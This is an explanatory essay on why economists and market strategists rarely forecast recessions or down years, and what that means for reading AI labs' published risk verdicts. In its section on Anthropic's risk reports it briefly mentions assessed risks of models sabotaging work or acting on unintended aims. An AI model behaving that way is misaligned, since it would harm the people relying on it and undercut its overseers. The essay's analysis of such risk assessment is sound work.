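# Why institutional forecasters rarely predict a bad year, and what that implies for AI labs' risk statements

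## What counts as predicting a bad year

Many organisations publish forecasts under their own name that governments, investors and the public plan around. These organisations seldom predict a recession, a market fall or an accident of their own before it happens. For example, in January 2008 the economists polled each month by the survey firm Consensus Economics expected, on average, that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009. It shrank by about 3%. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) shows that this average, called the consensus forecast, slid over two years and reached −3% only as 2009 ended.

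A second survey, the Blue Chip, followed the same pattern. In January 2008 the consensus was for a slightly sluggish start to the year and then gradual improvement, according to the Atlanta Fed (2008), a regional arm of the US central bank. By 10 October forecasters expected the economy to shrink, or come close to it, until the second quarter of 2009. In January 2009 they expected it to shrink by 1.1%, about a third of the actual decline.

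Did these forecasters predict the recession? In January 2008 they plainly didn't. A year later they had the direction right and the depth badly wrong, and by then the recession was 13 months old. So the answer depends on the date of the forecast and on how close is close enough. An and colleagues use a simple rule. A recession is a calendar year in which output falls, and forecasters predicted it if their consensus for that year was below zero. They then apply the rule at fixed dates, because a forecast from October of the year itself is hardly a forecast. (In April of the year before, the consensus passed this test for 5 recessions out of 153.)

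Institutional forecasters include international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which publish growth forecasts for most of the world. Central banks forecast inflation and output to set interest rates, and finance ministries forecast them to estimate tax revenue. Private banks forecast for their clients. Rating agencies forecast which borrowers will default and publish the results as letter grades. Some firms also forecast their own hazards. An oil company estimates the chance of a blowout, a bank estimates what its traders could lose, and an AI lab estimates whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. These firms control the hazard, hold most of the evidence about it and usually decide what to publish.

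Institutional forecasters may rarely predict a bad year because bad years are hard to foresee. Another explanation is career risk, the harm a forecaster expects to their pay or reputation from being wrong alone. Career risk encourages herding, which means moving a published forecast away from one's own estimate and towards what others have said. A third explanation is that the people who pay for forecasts don't want bad news. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for how much a reader should be reassured when an AI lab's report describes a risk as "low".

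### Points and probabilities

A point forecast is a single number or outcome, such as 2% growth. A probability forecast is a stated chance that an event will happen by a given date, such as a 12% chance that output falls next year. The 3% of January 2008 was a point forecast, and a point forecast can leave out a great deal that the forecaster believes. Take an economist with these (invented) beliefs about next year:

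| Growth | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 1% | 18% |
| −3% | 12% |

The most likely value, or mode, is 3%. The median, the value that splits the probability in half, is 2%. The mean, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 0.40 × 3 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 + 0.12 × (−3) = 1.62%. The economist could honestly publish any of these, and a reader would learn nothing from it about the roughly one-in-eight chance of a recession. If the possible recession were twice as deep, at −6%, the mean would drop to 1.26%, but the mode and the median would stay the same.

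The mean, median and mode differ here because the distribution has a longer tail on the bad side than on the good side. In a symmetric distribution with a single peak, they coincide. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) point out that a rational survey respondent may report any of the three or some blend of them, so they had to devise tests of rationality that work without knowing which. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Tilmann Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a point forecast should specify beforehand either the quantity wanted or how errors will be scored. The best answer is the mean if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median if it is the absolute size of the error. Without such an instruction, a reader can't tell whether "2% growth" leaves out the possible recession or already averages it in.

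Skew matters even more for accidents. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that costs $1 billion, and otherwise loses nothing. The most likely loss and the median loss are both zero. The mean is $10 million, an amount the plant will never lose in any year. A useful forecast for a hazard like this gives the probability of the loss and its size.

### Misses, false alarms and calibration

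A miss is a bad outcome that nobody forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast of a bad outcome that didn't happen. Anyone can avoid misses by predicting disaster every year, but this produces more false alarms. The economist Nouriel Roubini predicted the 2007–2009 recession, but *The Forecasting Performance of Business Economists During the Great Recession* notes that he had been predicting such a decline for years and had the timing wrong. A warning with no date can never be a false alarm, so it deserves less credit when a bad year arrives.

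To judge whether a forecaster has too many misses, one needs the base rate, which is how often the event happens across comparable cases. An and colleagues count 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years between 1992 and 2014, a base rate of 12%. Recessions are therefore uncommon in any one year, but a forecaster should expect to encounter them over a career. The base rate depends on which cases are treated as comparable. A country in a banking crisis should be compared with other countries in one, where the rate may be much higher. A new technology may have no obvious comparison group.

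Probability forecasts need a different test, because one outcome can't refute them. If a forecaster gives a recession a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been right. We can instead check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. But calibration isn't enough. Someone who had said "12%" for every country in every year of that sample would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't have helped anyone identify which countries were in trouble.

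A proper scoring rule rewards both qualities. It scores probability forecasts so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The usual example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the chance is 12% and writes 12% expects a penalty of 0.12 × 0.88² + 0.88 × 0.12², or about 0.106. Writing 0% raises the expected penalty to 0.12, and writing 50% raises it to 0.25. Because 0% scores only slightly worse than the honest forecast, a forecaster with some outside reason to prefer zero might well write it anyway.

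### Ignorance, silence and vagueness

People who complain that "nobody saw it coming" tend to run together three different failures.

Ignorance means failing to foresee the bad outcome at all. It happens when the data arrive late, the models can't produce large swings, or the cause is an event, such as a war, whose timing nobody could have predicted. Late data contributed in 2008, when the figures available at the time showed no fall in US output until the third quarter, well into the recession.

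Silence means foreseeing the outcome and not saying so. An and colleagues allow for this when they write that forecasters lack either the information or the incentives to forecast recessions, since being wrong may hurt their reputation more than being right helps it. The published number is 3% whether the forecaster is silent or ignorant, so telling the two apart requires evidence of what the forecaster privately believed, such as internal documents or anonymous forecasts, or a change in the forecaster's incentives without changing their information.

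A prediction of a bad year is vague if no outcome could contradict it. Vague statements are common. *The Forecasting Performance of Business Economists* had to convert the economists' published statements into numbers before evaluating them, because most were qualitative. Central banks are partly vague when they publish a central forecast and add that the risks lie "to the downside". This commonly means that they expect the result to come in below the central forecast. The two statements can be consistent, because if the central forecast is the most likely value and the distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes, the mean lies below that forecast. But the phrase doesn't give the chance of a bad year or how bad it would be.

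Numbers can remove some of the vagueness. Many central banks publish fan charts, in which bands around the central forecast show the range of likely outcomes and widen with time. More of them now add scenarios that work through the effects of a specific risk, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS also warns that too much stress on uncertainty can hide what policymakers expect. Some vagueness is an honest response to not knowing, but it still leaves the reader with nothing to check.

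### What an AI lab forecasts when it calls a risk low

A risk statement is any document in which an AI lab says how dangerous its own models are. Its verdict is its conclusion, such as "very low" or "threshold not reached". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published four kinds of risk statement, and these are convenient examples.

A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the results of tests on that model, including tests for dangerous abilities. A risk report is broader. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses all the company's activities, including models that only its own staff use, and considers safeguards as well as abilities. It covers only catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A new edition is due every three to six months.

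A threshold decision settles whether a model has reached a warning threshold, a capability or rate of progress that the lab has said in advance will trigger further safeguards or review. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It applies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. The word "expect" makes the second condition an explicit forecast. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms together, and a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. The earlier text could be read as doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and a lab could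 reach one of those thresholds years before the other. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress.

The remaining kind is the securities filing, in which a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned that its technology "could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026). Anthropic also said its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). This is far more alarming than "very low", but the two are consistent, because anything with a probability above zero "could" happen.

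External evaluators, bodies outside a lab that test its models or review its risk statements, contribute to some of these documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August edition for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or to redact it, meaning to remove material from the published version, and made no redactions. Anthropic's policy allows the company to redact its own risk reports for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but commits it to disclose that each redaction exists.

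A safety assessment makes a forecast. Much of its text describes tests already done, but its verdict is about the future. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of AI actions that contribute to "later catastrophic outcomes". The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more openly probabilistic, with headings that call one possibility "very unlikely" and another "somewhat unlikely". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, the report treats the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) as an expected harm, splits it by type of misalignment, and breaks each part into factors. These are roughly how likely that type is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards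 are to fail. The report rates these factors in words and leaves at least one unrated.

Expected harm is a mean, so skewed outcomes cause the same trouble here. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a billion people is a low probability, but its expected toll is a million deaths. Readers need to know whether "low" describes the probability or the expected harm, and whose systems the risk comes from. Anthropic's February report assesses both the risk that its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These are different forecasts and could deserve different words.

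Verbal risk ratings are hard to check. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised one verdict from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Readers learned the direction of the change but not its size, and a few years of waiting won't help them much. If the true chance of catastrophe were 10% a year, five years without one would still be more likely than not (0.9⁵ is about 59%). If it were one in ten thousand, five such years would be almost certain. A lab could write "low" in either case and probably have nothing to correct five years later. Recession forecasts, by contrast, can be checked by counting, because recessions are common enough across enough countries.

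## How often recessions and market falls have been predicted

An and colleagues have done much of this counting. For 63 countries, 29 advanced and 34 emerging, they compare the consensus of private forecasters with the forecasts the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes each April and October in its *World Economic Outlook*. The table below shows how many of the 153 recessions the consensus and the IMF had each predicted at four dates. The average error is actual growth minus forecast growth in the recession years, in percentage points.

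| Forecast made in | Consensus: predicted | Consensus: false alarms | Consensus: average error | IMF: predicted | IMF: false alarms | IMF: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 | 6 | 14 | −5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 | 17 | 11 | −5.15 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | −2.01 | 81 | 24 | −1.94 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | −0.41 | 113 | 27 | −0.52 |

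In April of the year before a recession, forecasters expected growth of about 3% on average and were wrong by almost six points, so few of the early misses can have been close. The rule does count a forecast of 0.1% growth followed by a 0.1% fall as a miss, and a few of the recessions were that small.

Readers could learn almost nothing from an early forecast of growth. In April of the year before, the consensus forecast was for growth in 1,293 country-years, and a recession followed in 148 of them, or 11.4%, close to the base rate of 11.7% across the whole sample. Forecasts of recession were more informative, because 5 out of 13 came true, but there were only 13 of them, compared with 153 recessions. Forecasts of growth had become reassuring by October of the year being forecast, when only 3% were wrong.

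By October of the year before each recession, forecasters had lowered their consensus forecast in 134 of the 153 cases. But the cuts were much too small, reducing the average error by about one point out of six.

The 153 recessions aren't all separate tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009, and anyone who missed the global financial crisis missed most of those together. The IMF's record also adds little independent confirmation, since An and colleagues found that its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the consensus. But the record was poor before the crisis too, since neither the consensus nor the IMF had predicted any of the 70 recessions before 2008 by April of the year before each one.

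Older studies found the same. Loungani (2001), in *How accurate are private sector forecasts?*, examined consensus forecasts from 1989 to 1998 and called their record of failure to predict recessions "virtually unblemished". Euromoney's *A load of crystal balls* reported IMF research showing that private forecasters since 1989 had predicted none of 39 recessions a year ahead. The San Francisco Fed (2002) pointed out that the United States alone has had too few recessions for reliable statistics, but it cited earlier research in which forecasters had failed to recognise three US recessions in a row even while they were happening.

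The largest count comes from Andrew Brigden, chief economist at Fathom Consulting, who went through 30 years of IMF forecasts for 194 countries in early 2019 and found 469 recessions. The IMF had predicted four of them by April of the year before (two in Equatorial Guinea, one in Papua New Guinea and one in Nauru) and 13 by that October. Its forecasts for the following year also included 24 false alarms in April and 23 in October. By April of the recession year, it had spotted only 41% of the recessions in advanced economies.

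Brigden's four successes are hard to reconcile with the six that An and colleagues credit to the IMF, because none of his three countries is in their sample. They probably counted different things. Under An and colleagues' rule, Greece counts as six recessions because it shrank every year from 2008 to 2013, while Brigden seems to have counted only the first year of each downturn. Predicting that a shrinking economy will keep shrinking is much easier than predicting that a growing one will stop growing, and all six of the IMF's successes in the smaller sample date from 2008 or later, when long slumps were common. If this explanation is right, the record of predicting the start of recessions is even worse than 5 or 6 out of 153.

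Counting correct forecasts can also overstate forecasters' skill. When Brigden published his tally, his own firm had been warning for nearly a year that an overheating US economy would cause a global recession in 2020. According to Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019), 42% of members surveyed by the National Association for Business Economics expected a US recession to begin in 2020. A recession did begin that year, but a pandemic caused it. A simple count marks these forecasts as correct, although the reasoning behind them had nothing to do with the pandemic.

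### Is the IMF too optimistic?

A forecaster who misses every recession isn't necessarily too optimistic on average, because slightly low forecasts in ordinary years could offset the misses. Economists have tested the IMF's forecasts for optimism many times, and the results depend on the years studied and how far ahead the IMF was forecasting. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in short-term growth forecasts but an upward bias in forecasts two to five years ahead. *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts* (Sholomytskyi, 2026) describes the optimism of the growth forecasts as well established, and confirms it for 29 economies between 1999 and 2023.

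In *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* (2014), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office wrote that it was "difficult to argue that there is a consistent institutional bias". It found that forecasts were too high on average in the 1990s and too low for several years in the mid-2000s. A study weighted towards the 1990s will therefore find much more optimism than one that also includes the 2000s.

The measured bias in their figures comes mostly from recession years. For forecasts made in spring for the following year, the median error was −0.29 points overall, −6.27 in recession years and zero in all other years, when growth came in above the forecast about as often as below it. So the IMF's numbers were close to a good forecast of growth if no recession happened. (This is for all countries pooled together. In low-income countries the forecasts were slightly too high even in ordinary years.) At a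 horizon of about a year, then, the IMF's optimism is largely a failure to predict recessions. Its optimism at longer horizons looks like a more separate problem.

Newer research examines how the IMF reacts to news. If forecasters use new information properly, the direction of their last revision should not predict their errors. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, tested this on data from 188 countries going back to 1990. They pooled growth with eight other measures, such as employment, investment and exports, and compared upward with downward revisions. When the IMF raised a forecast for the following year by one point, the outcome tended to fall short of the new forecast by about 0.4 points. When it cut one by a point, the outcome tended to exceed the new forecast by about 0.26 points. For forecasts three years ahead, the shortfall after a one-point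 increase was about 0.49 points, while the excess after a one-point cut was about 0.05 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The IMF overreacts to good news more than to bad news, which makes its forecasts optimistic. If it were playing down bad news, its cuts would be too small, and outcomes would come in below even the reduced forecasts. On average this didn't happen, except with unemployment. But the average covers all years, and an institution could handle routine bad news well and the start of a recession badly.

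Sholomytskyi found another flaw, which may matter more for recessions. Growth rates in different countries move together more than the IMF's forecasts for those countries do, and this gap didn't narrow between 1999 and 2023. The forecasts appear to make too little use of growth in the United States and China. Economists who forecast each country partly in isolation will probably struggle with a year like 2009, when 40 of the 63 economies in the sample shrank.

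The IMF's recent errors have gone in both directions. Its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* reports that the world economy had been doing better than expected before that year's war with Iran.

### Forecasts of share prices

Around the start of each year, investment banks' strategists publish targets for where the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, will end that year. Up to the start of 2019, they had not forecast a down year this century, and their average forecast over two decades was a 9% gain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2018 was a year to forget for stock strategists*. They expected an 8% gain in 2018, but the index fell 6%. They then forecast a 19% gain for 2019, their most optimistic view at that time of year since at least 1998.

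The market usually rises, so a strategist who always predicts a gain will be right about the direction in most years. But the index fell in seven of the 23 years from 2000 to 2022 (2000, 2001, 2002, 2008, 2015, 2018 and 2022), and the average forecast missed every one of those declines. The miss was especially bad in 2022, when the index in early December was more than 300 points below the lowest target any strategist had set 12 months before, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2022).

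The same article reported that the strategists' average forecast for 2023 was a fall of slightly more than 1%, the first negative average since at least 1999. Shares instead rose by about 24%, so the only down year that the average forecast predicted between 2000 and 2023 did not happen. The 17 individual forecasts for 2023 ranged from a 10% gain to a 17% fall, the widest range since 2009.

For 2026 the strategists went back to predicting a gain, of 11% on average. Their targets ran from 7,000 to 8,100, the narrowest range since at least 2018, according to Jonathan Levin's annual scorecard in Advisor Perspectives (2025). He calculated that the average forecast was off by double digits in each of the eight years before 2025, when it was about three points too low. The most prominent bear, Peter Berezin of BCA Research, wasn't in the survey. He set a target of 5,280 and argued that an "AI reality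 check" would sink share prices and then tip the US into recession. His forecast for 2025, also the most bearish, was wrong.

The index reached a record of 7,818 on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had dropped more than 10% below that peak, and it then had its best week since April 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). On 4 December AI shares fell sharply again and wiped out that week's gain, as the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported. This left the index near 7,300. In November the French bank Société Générale said the index was on course to gain about 7% for the year. If that holds, the strategists will have been right about the direction but will have overestimated the gain by a few percentage points. To reach Berezin's target, the index would have to fall by more than a quarter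 in the last few weeks of the year.

The forecasts for 2027 are higher still. The 11 brokerages in Reuters' *Major brokerages see S&P 500 index extending gains in 2027* (2026) expect an average gain of about 17%, and their lowest target, 8,200, is well above the current level. A slightly different group of targets, collected in Ro's *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (2026), implies gains of 6.9% to 23.3% from the close on 4 December. In the middle of November's fall, one chief investment officer predicted a 45% rise, according to Ma's *Stock market correction?* (2026).

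Bank of America has the lowest target in Ro's list, a gain of about 7%. Its strategists list serious concerns: more new shares for investors to absorb, less predictable earnings, and doubts about how long the AI investment boom can last. Neither the target nor these concerns show how likely a down year is in 2027.

### The recession that economists expected in 2023

The main exception to this record is the US recession that most economists predicted for 2023. US inflation had risen above 6%, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring it down. Many economists believed this would cause high unemployment and a recession, as it had in the 1970s. In October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the probability of a recession within 12 months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). The Mortgage Bankers Association expected a recession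 in the first half of 2023, and *The Economist* called a global recession "inevitable". But the US economy grew in 2023 and unemployment stayed low.

Some economists did better. Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, was one of the few who hadn't thought a recession was inevitable. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told Axios that he had "always said there was a significant risk of recession, but no certainty". His statement is hard to score because "significant" could mean 20% or 70%. Bloomberg Economics' numerical forecast got a Brier penalty of 1, the worst possible, while a forecast of 40% would have got 0.16.

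The counts above might not have included this false alarm. An economy can shrink for two quarters and still grow over the calendar year, which is why the US recession of 2001 isn't among An and colleagues' 153. An economist could therefore have predicted a short recession in early 2023 while forecasting growth for the year as a whole. The 2023 error was mainly in answers to the question "will there be a recession?", while the long record of misses is mainly in growth forecasts. Forecasters might be more willing to predict a recession when asked directly, so the two records shouldn't simply be added together.

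The exception shows that institutions sometimes do forecast a bad year, under their own names and with great confidence. Their forecasts also seem to depend on what is already happening when they write. Axios noted that such predictions mostly reflect the present, and in late 2022 share prices were down nearly 20%. The strategists had grown gloomier as 2022 went on. This fits the pattern in recession forecasts, where the number of correct predictions jumps once the bad year has begun.

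Current conditions can't fully explain these forecasts, though. Strategists were unusually optimistic after the market fell in 2018, and they forecast large gains again after it dropped in November 2026. Forecasters may have been more pessimistic in 2022 because they could point to a specific cause with a well-known precedent. Herding may also have contributed, since a forecaster who predicted a recession late that year was one of many.

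The false alarm barely changes the conclusion that institutions rarely predict a bad year in advance, since forecasters missed 148 of 153 recessions. It happened once, in one country, and many of the forecasters who got it wrong relied on the same argument about interest rates, so it is closer to one mistake than to dozens. But the false alarm is a reason to doubt that readers would be better off if forecasters simply predicted bad years more often. An investor who sold shares because of the one negative consensus since 1999 would have missed a 24% gain.

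## First view: a good forecaster would rarely predict a bad year

Suppose that growth is 2.5% in a normal year and −2% in a recession, and that the chance of a recession next year is 12%, the base rate. The mean forecast is then 0.88 × 2.5 + 0.12 × (−2) = 1.96%. If a forecaster raises their estimate of that chance to 30%, the mean only drops to 1.15%. It turns negative when the chance passes about 56%. A forecaster who publishes the most likely outcome, or the median, would keep forecasting 2.5% until the chance passed 50% and then switch to −2%.

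On this view, a forecaster could be skilled, honest and worried, and still almost never forecast a recession. Bad years are hard to foresee, the evidence rarely makes one more likely than not, and forecasters keep predicting growth until it does. This can explain the long list of misses without assuming that forecasters are cowardly.

The IMF's forecasts look more like the most likely outcome than the mean. In the example, a forecaster who always published the mean would be about half a point too low in every normal year, but the IMF's median error in such years was zero. Readers who treat the IMF's forecast as an average over possible outcomes will therefore expect slightly too much growth, even if the IMF is honest.

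### Why good forecasts vary less than outcomes

Now suppose a warning sign appears in one year out of four. When it appears, the chance of a recession is 30%, and otherwise it is 6%, which keeps the overall rate at 12%. The sign makes a recession five times as likely, but it lowers the mean forecast only from 2.23% to 1.15%, while a recession lowers growth from 2.5% to −2%. A forecaster who used the sign perfectly would still miss every recession under An and colleagues' rule. Publishing −2% whenever the sign appeared would catch most recessions, but seven in ten of those forecasts would be false alarms, and the average squared error in years with the sign would rise from 4.3 to 14.2.

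The same is true of good forecasts in general. If a forecaster's errors are correlated with the forecasts, the forecaster can do better by correcting for the correlation. Once no correlation is left, the variance of the outcomes equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the errors. The forecasts therefore vary less than the outcomes unless there are no errors.

People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, which makes good forecasts look bad. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a perfect forecaster could predict a third of the variance. A second forecaster, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Across the highest 5%, the extremist did better,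 with 1.61 against 2.12. By symmetry, a forecaster who always predicts a slump will look best to anyone who judges forecasts only during slumps.

Forecasters can face serious consequences when they fail to warn of a disaster. Lerch and colleagues mention the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after they failed to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

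*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and then averaging the outcomes in each group. Grouped this way, the early growth forecasts look less foolish, because recessions followed them about as often as the base rate implies. Similarly, an AI lab that honestly puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% a year should call one unlikely every year, so a long run of such statements isn't by itself evidence that the lab is hiding something.

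### What forecasters believed about the chance of a recession

All this assumes that forecasters rarely thought a recession was more likely than not. We can check this for the United States with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed now runs. Every quarter since 1968, forecasters in the survey have estimated the chance that GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. The Fed doesn't publish who gave which answer, so forecasters may be more candid.

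*Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lahiri and Wang, 2006) compares the survey's average answers with what happened between 1968 and 2004, when GDP fell in 14% of quarters. The skill score below is the percentage by which the survey's Brier score improves on the score from answering "14%" every time.

| Quarter being forecast | Average probability when GDP fell | Average probability when it didn't | Skill score |
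|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 56% | 14% | 36% |
| One ahead | 38% | 16% | 19% |
| Two ahead | 26% | 17% | 5% |
| Three ahead | 19% | 17% | 0% |
| Four ahead | 18% | 18% | −5% |

Four quarters ahead, forecasters put the chance of a fall in GDP at 18% on average, whether or not GDP went on to fall. At the two longest horizons, their average answer never exceeded 40%, even when a recession had already started. In the worked example, a 40% chance of recession still gives a mean forecast of 0.7% growth, and the mean turns negative only at about 56%. The comparison is rough because a bad year is more likely than any particular bad quarter, but 18% is far below 56%. If forecasters gave their true beliefs, their growth forecasts should have been positive.

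These probabilities were also reasonably well calibrated, in that Lahiri and Wang could not reject good calibration at any horizon. The long-range probabilities were about right on average but useless for telling which quarters would be bad.

The latest answers are just as flat. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 32 forecasters expected the US economy to grow by 2.2% in 2027. They put the chance of a fall in GDP at 20–22% for each of the next four quarters.

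Forecasters do much better at describing the present. *Are We in a Recession?* (Scavette 2014) found that their average probability for the current quarter was 60% during recessions and 12% the rest of the time. Even so, the probabilities weren't extreme enough. In 131 quarters the average was 20% or lower, and those probabilities implied that about ten of the quarters would be recessions, but none were. In another 15 quarters the average was between 30% and 50%, which implied about six recession quarters, and nine occurred. These are small samples, and Scavette used official recession dates, while the survey asks about GDP. Averaging may partly explain the pattern, because when forecasters have different evidence, the average of their probabilities tends to be closer to the middle than the probability that someone with all the evidence would give.

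They were also slow in 2008. The average probability was 47% in the first quarter, when the recession had already begun, and peaked at 94% a year later. But even the committee that dates US recessions didn't announce this one until December 2008, and it had taken five to nine months to announce each of the previous four.

The probability for the next quarter, nicknamed the anxious index, was 24% in late 2025, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*. In *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, Rekenthaler counted a warning each time the index first rose above 30%, which gave ten warnings between 1968 and 2024. Eight corresponded to recessions, and two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms. Most of the warnings came after the recession had started, which makes the record less impressive. For example, the index was 17.9% in August 1990, a month into a recession, and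 reached 41.5% in November.

A threshold of 20% would have given earlier warnings of the downturns that began in 1980 and 2007, but also several more false alarms. In the 2022 false alarm, the index had reached 47.2% by the fourth quarter, according to the investment blog Yardeni QuickTakes. In the worked example, even a reading that high would leave the mean forecast at 0.4% growth.

Newer data haven't removed this trade-off. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026) compared two kinds of forecasts up to a year ahead, those based on beliefs and sentiment and those based on conventional economic and financial indicators. The sentiment forecasts identified more downturns but also raised more false alarms.

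### Missed booms and slow revisions

Forecasters also miss booms, which suggests that they aren't only avoiding bad news. An and colleagues studied 175 booms, defined as years when growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasters started out expecting an ordinary year and began raising their forecasts around the middle of the year before. In December of the boom year, their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low, whereas in recession years they had come within half a point of actual growth by October.

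An and colleagues conclude that forecasters miss recessions to some extent because they lack information rather than incentives, since models that can't produce large swings would miss both booms and recessions. The missed booms are good evidence against a simple aversion to bad news, but weaker evidence against career risk, because a forecaster who stays close to the consensus will miss booms too. Even good forecasts will also look too low if we select the best years after the fact, and too high if we select the worst.

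Recessions are hard to predict even when they don't follow a currency or debt crisis, so the difficulty of timing crises can't be the whole explanation. When An and colleagues left out the recessions that followed such crises, their results barely changed.

Forecasters also seem to revise too slowly. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus wrote that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". Forecasters who expect to cut a forecast again next month should make the whole cut now, so one revision should not help predict the next. But An and colleagues found that when the consensus fell by one point between October and April, it tended to fall by a further 0.35 points by the following October. For the IMF's forecasts, the further fall was 0.21 points.

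This can happen even when no forecaster is reluctant to admit bad news. Suppose some news means that growth will be two points lower, and each forecaster learns of it through a separate, noisy source. If half the variation in what they see is noise, each should cut their forecast by half the drop they see. The noise averages out across forecasters, so the consensus falls by one point and still has another point to fall. Each forecaster has responded correctly, but an outsider could predict the next cut from the last one.

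Economists call this slowness information rigidity. Aktuğ and Rezghi tested the IMF's forecasts for it using a method devised by Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko. If forecasters give new information a weight of G, the remaining error should be (1 − G)/G times the revision. In the example, G is a half, so the remaining error should equal the revision. As Aktuğ and Rezghi explain, Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that the US consensus underreacts to news, while Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters in the same survey overreact. Both can be true if forecasters overreact to their own information but can't see everyone else's. This is only a partial defence of the slow consensus, because forecasters can read the published consensus and should learn from its movements.

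Slow revision probably explains only a small part of the record. In this simple model, a further fall of 0.35 points means that forecasters absorb about 65% of the news in six months and 88% in a year. That would make their forecasts some months late, but not six points too high. The slowness also seems to fade in recession years, when it would matter most. An and colleagues found no significant link between successive revisions in those years, although their estimates for that period are imprecise.

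### Evidence that forecasters could have used

If ignorance and sound statistics fully explained why forecasters rarely predict a bad year, a recession could still surprise them, but nobody could predict their errors from data they already had when they made their forecasts.

The yield curve is the best-known evidence that they do. Its slope, or yield spread, is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. Short rates rise when the central bank tightens policy, and long rates stay low if investors expect it to cut rates later, as it usually does in a recession. A narrow or negative spread is therefore a sign that a recession may be coming. In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams used the spread in a simple statistical model to estimate the probability of recession. The model predicted recessions a few quarters ahead better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters,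 which had no skill at that range.

Later researchers have confirmed the result. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, added the 2007–2009 recession, changed the start and end dates, and tried other measures of actual output, and the model still performed better. *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, also lists a successful 2024 replication by Coe and Vahey.

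The forecasters could look up the spread on any day, so they did not lack data. But picking the right indicator is easier after decades of research than it was in 1970, and any single indicator can stop working. The yield curve inverted in 2022, meaning that short rates rose above long ones, and no US recession followed in 2023. Still, the model's success in the 2007–2009 recession is hard to attribute to hindsight, because economists had been writing about the yield curve for about two decades by then.

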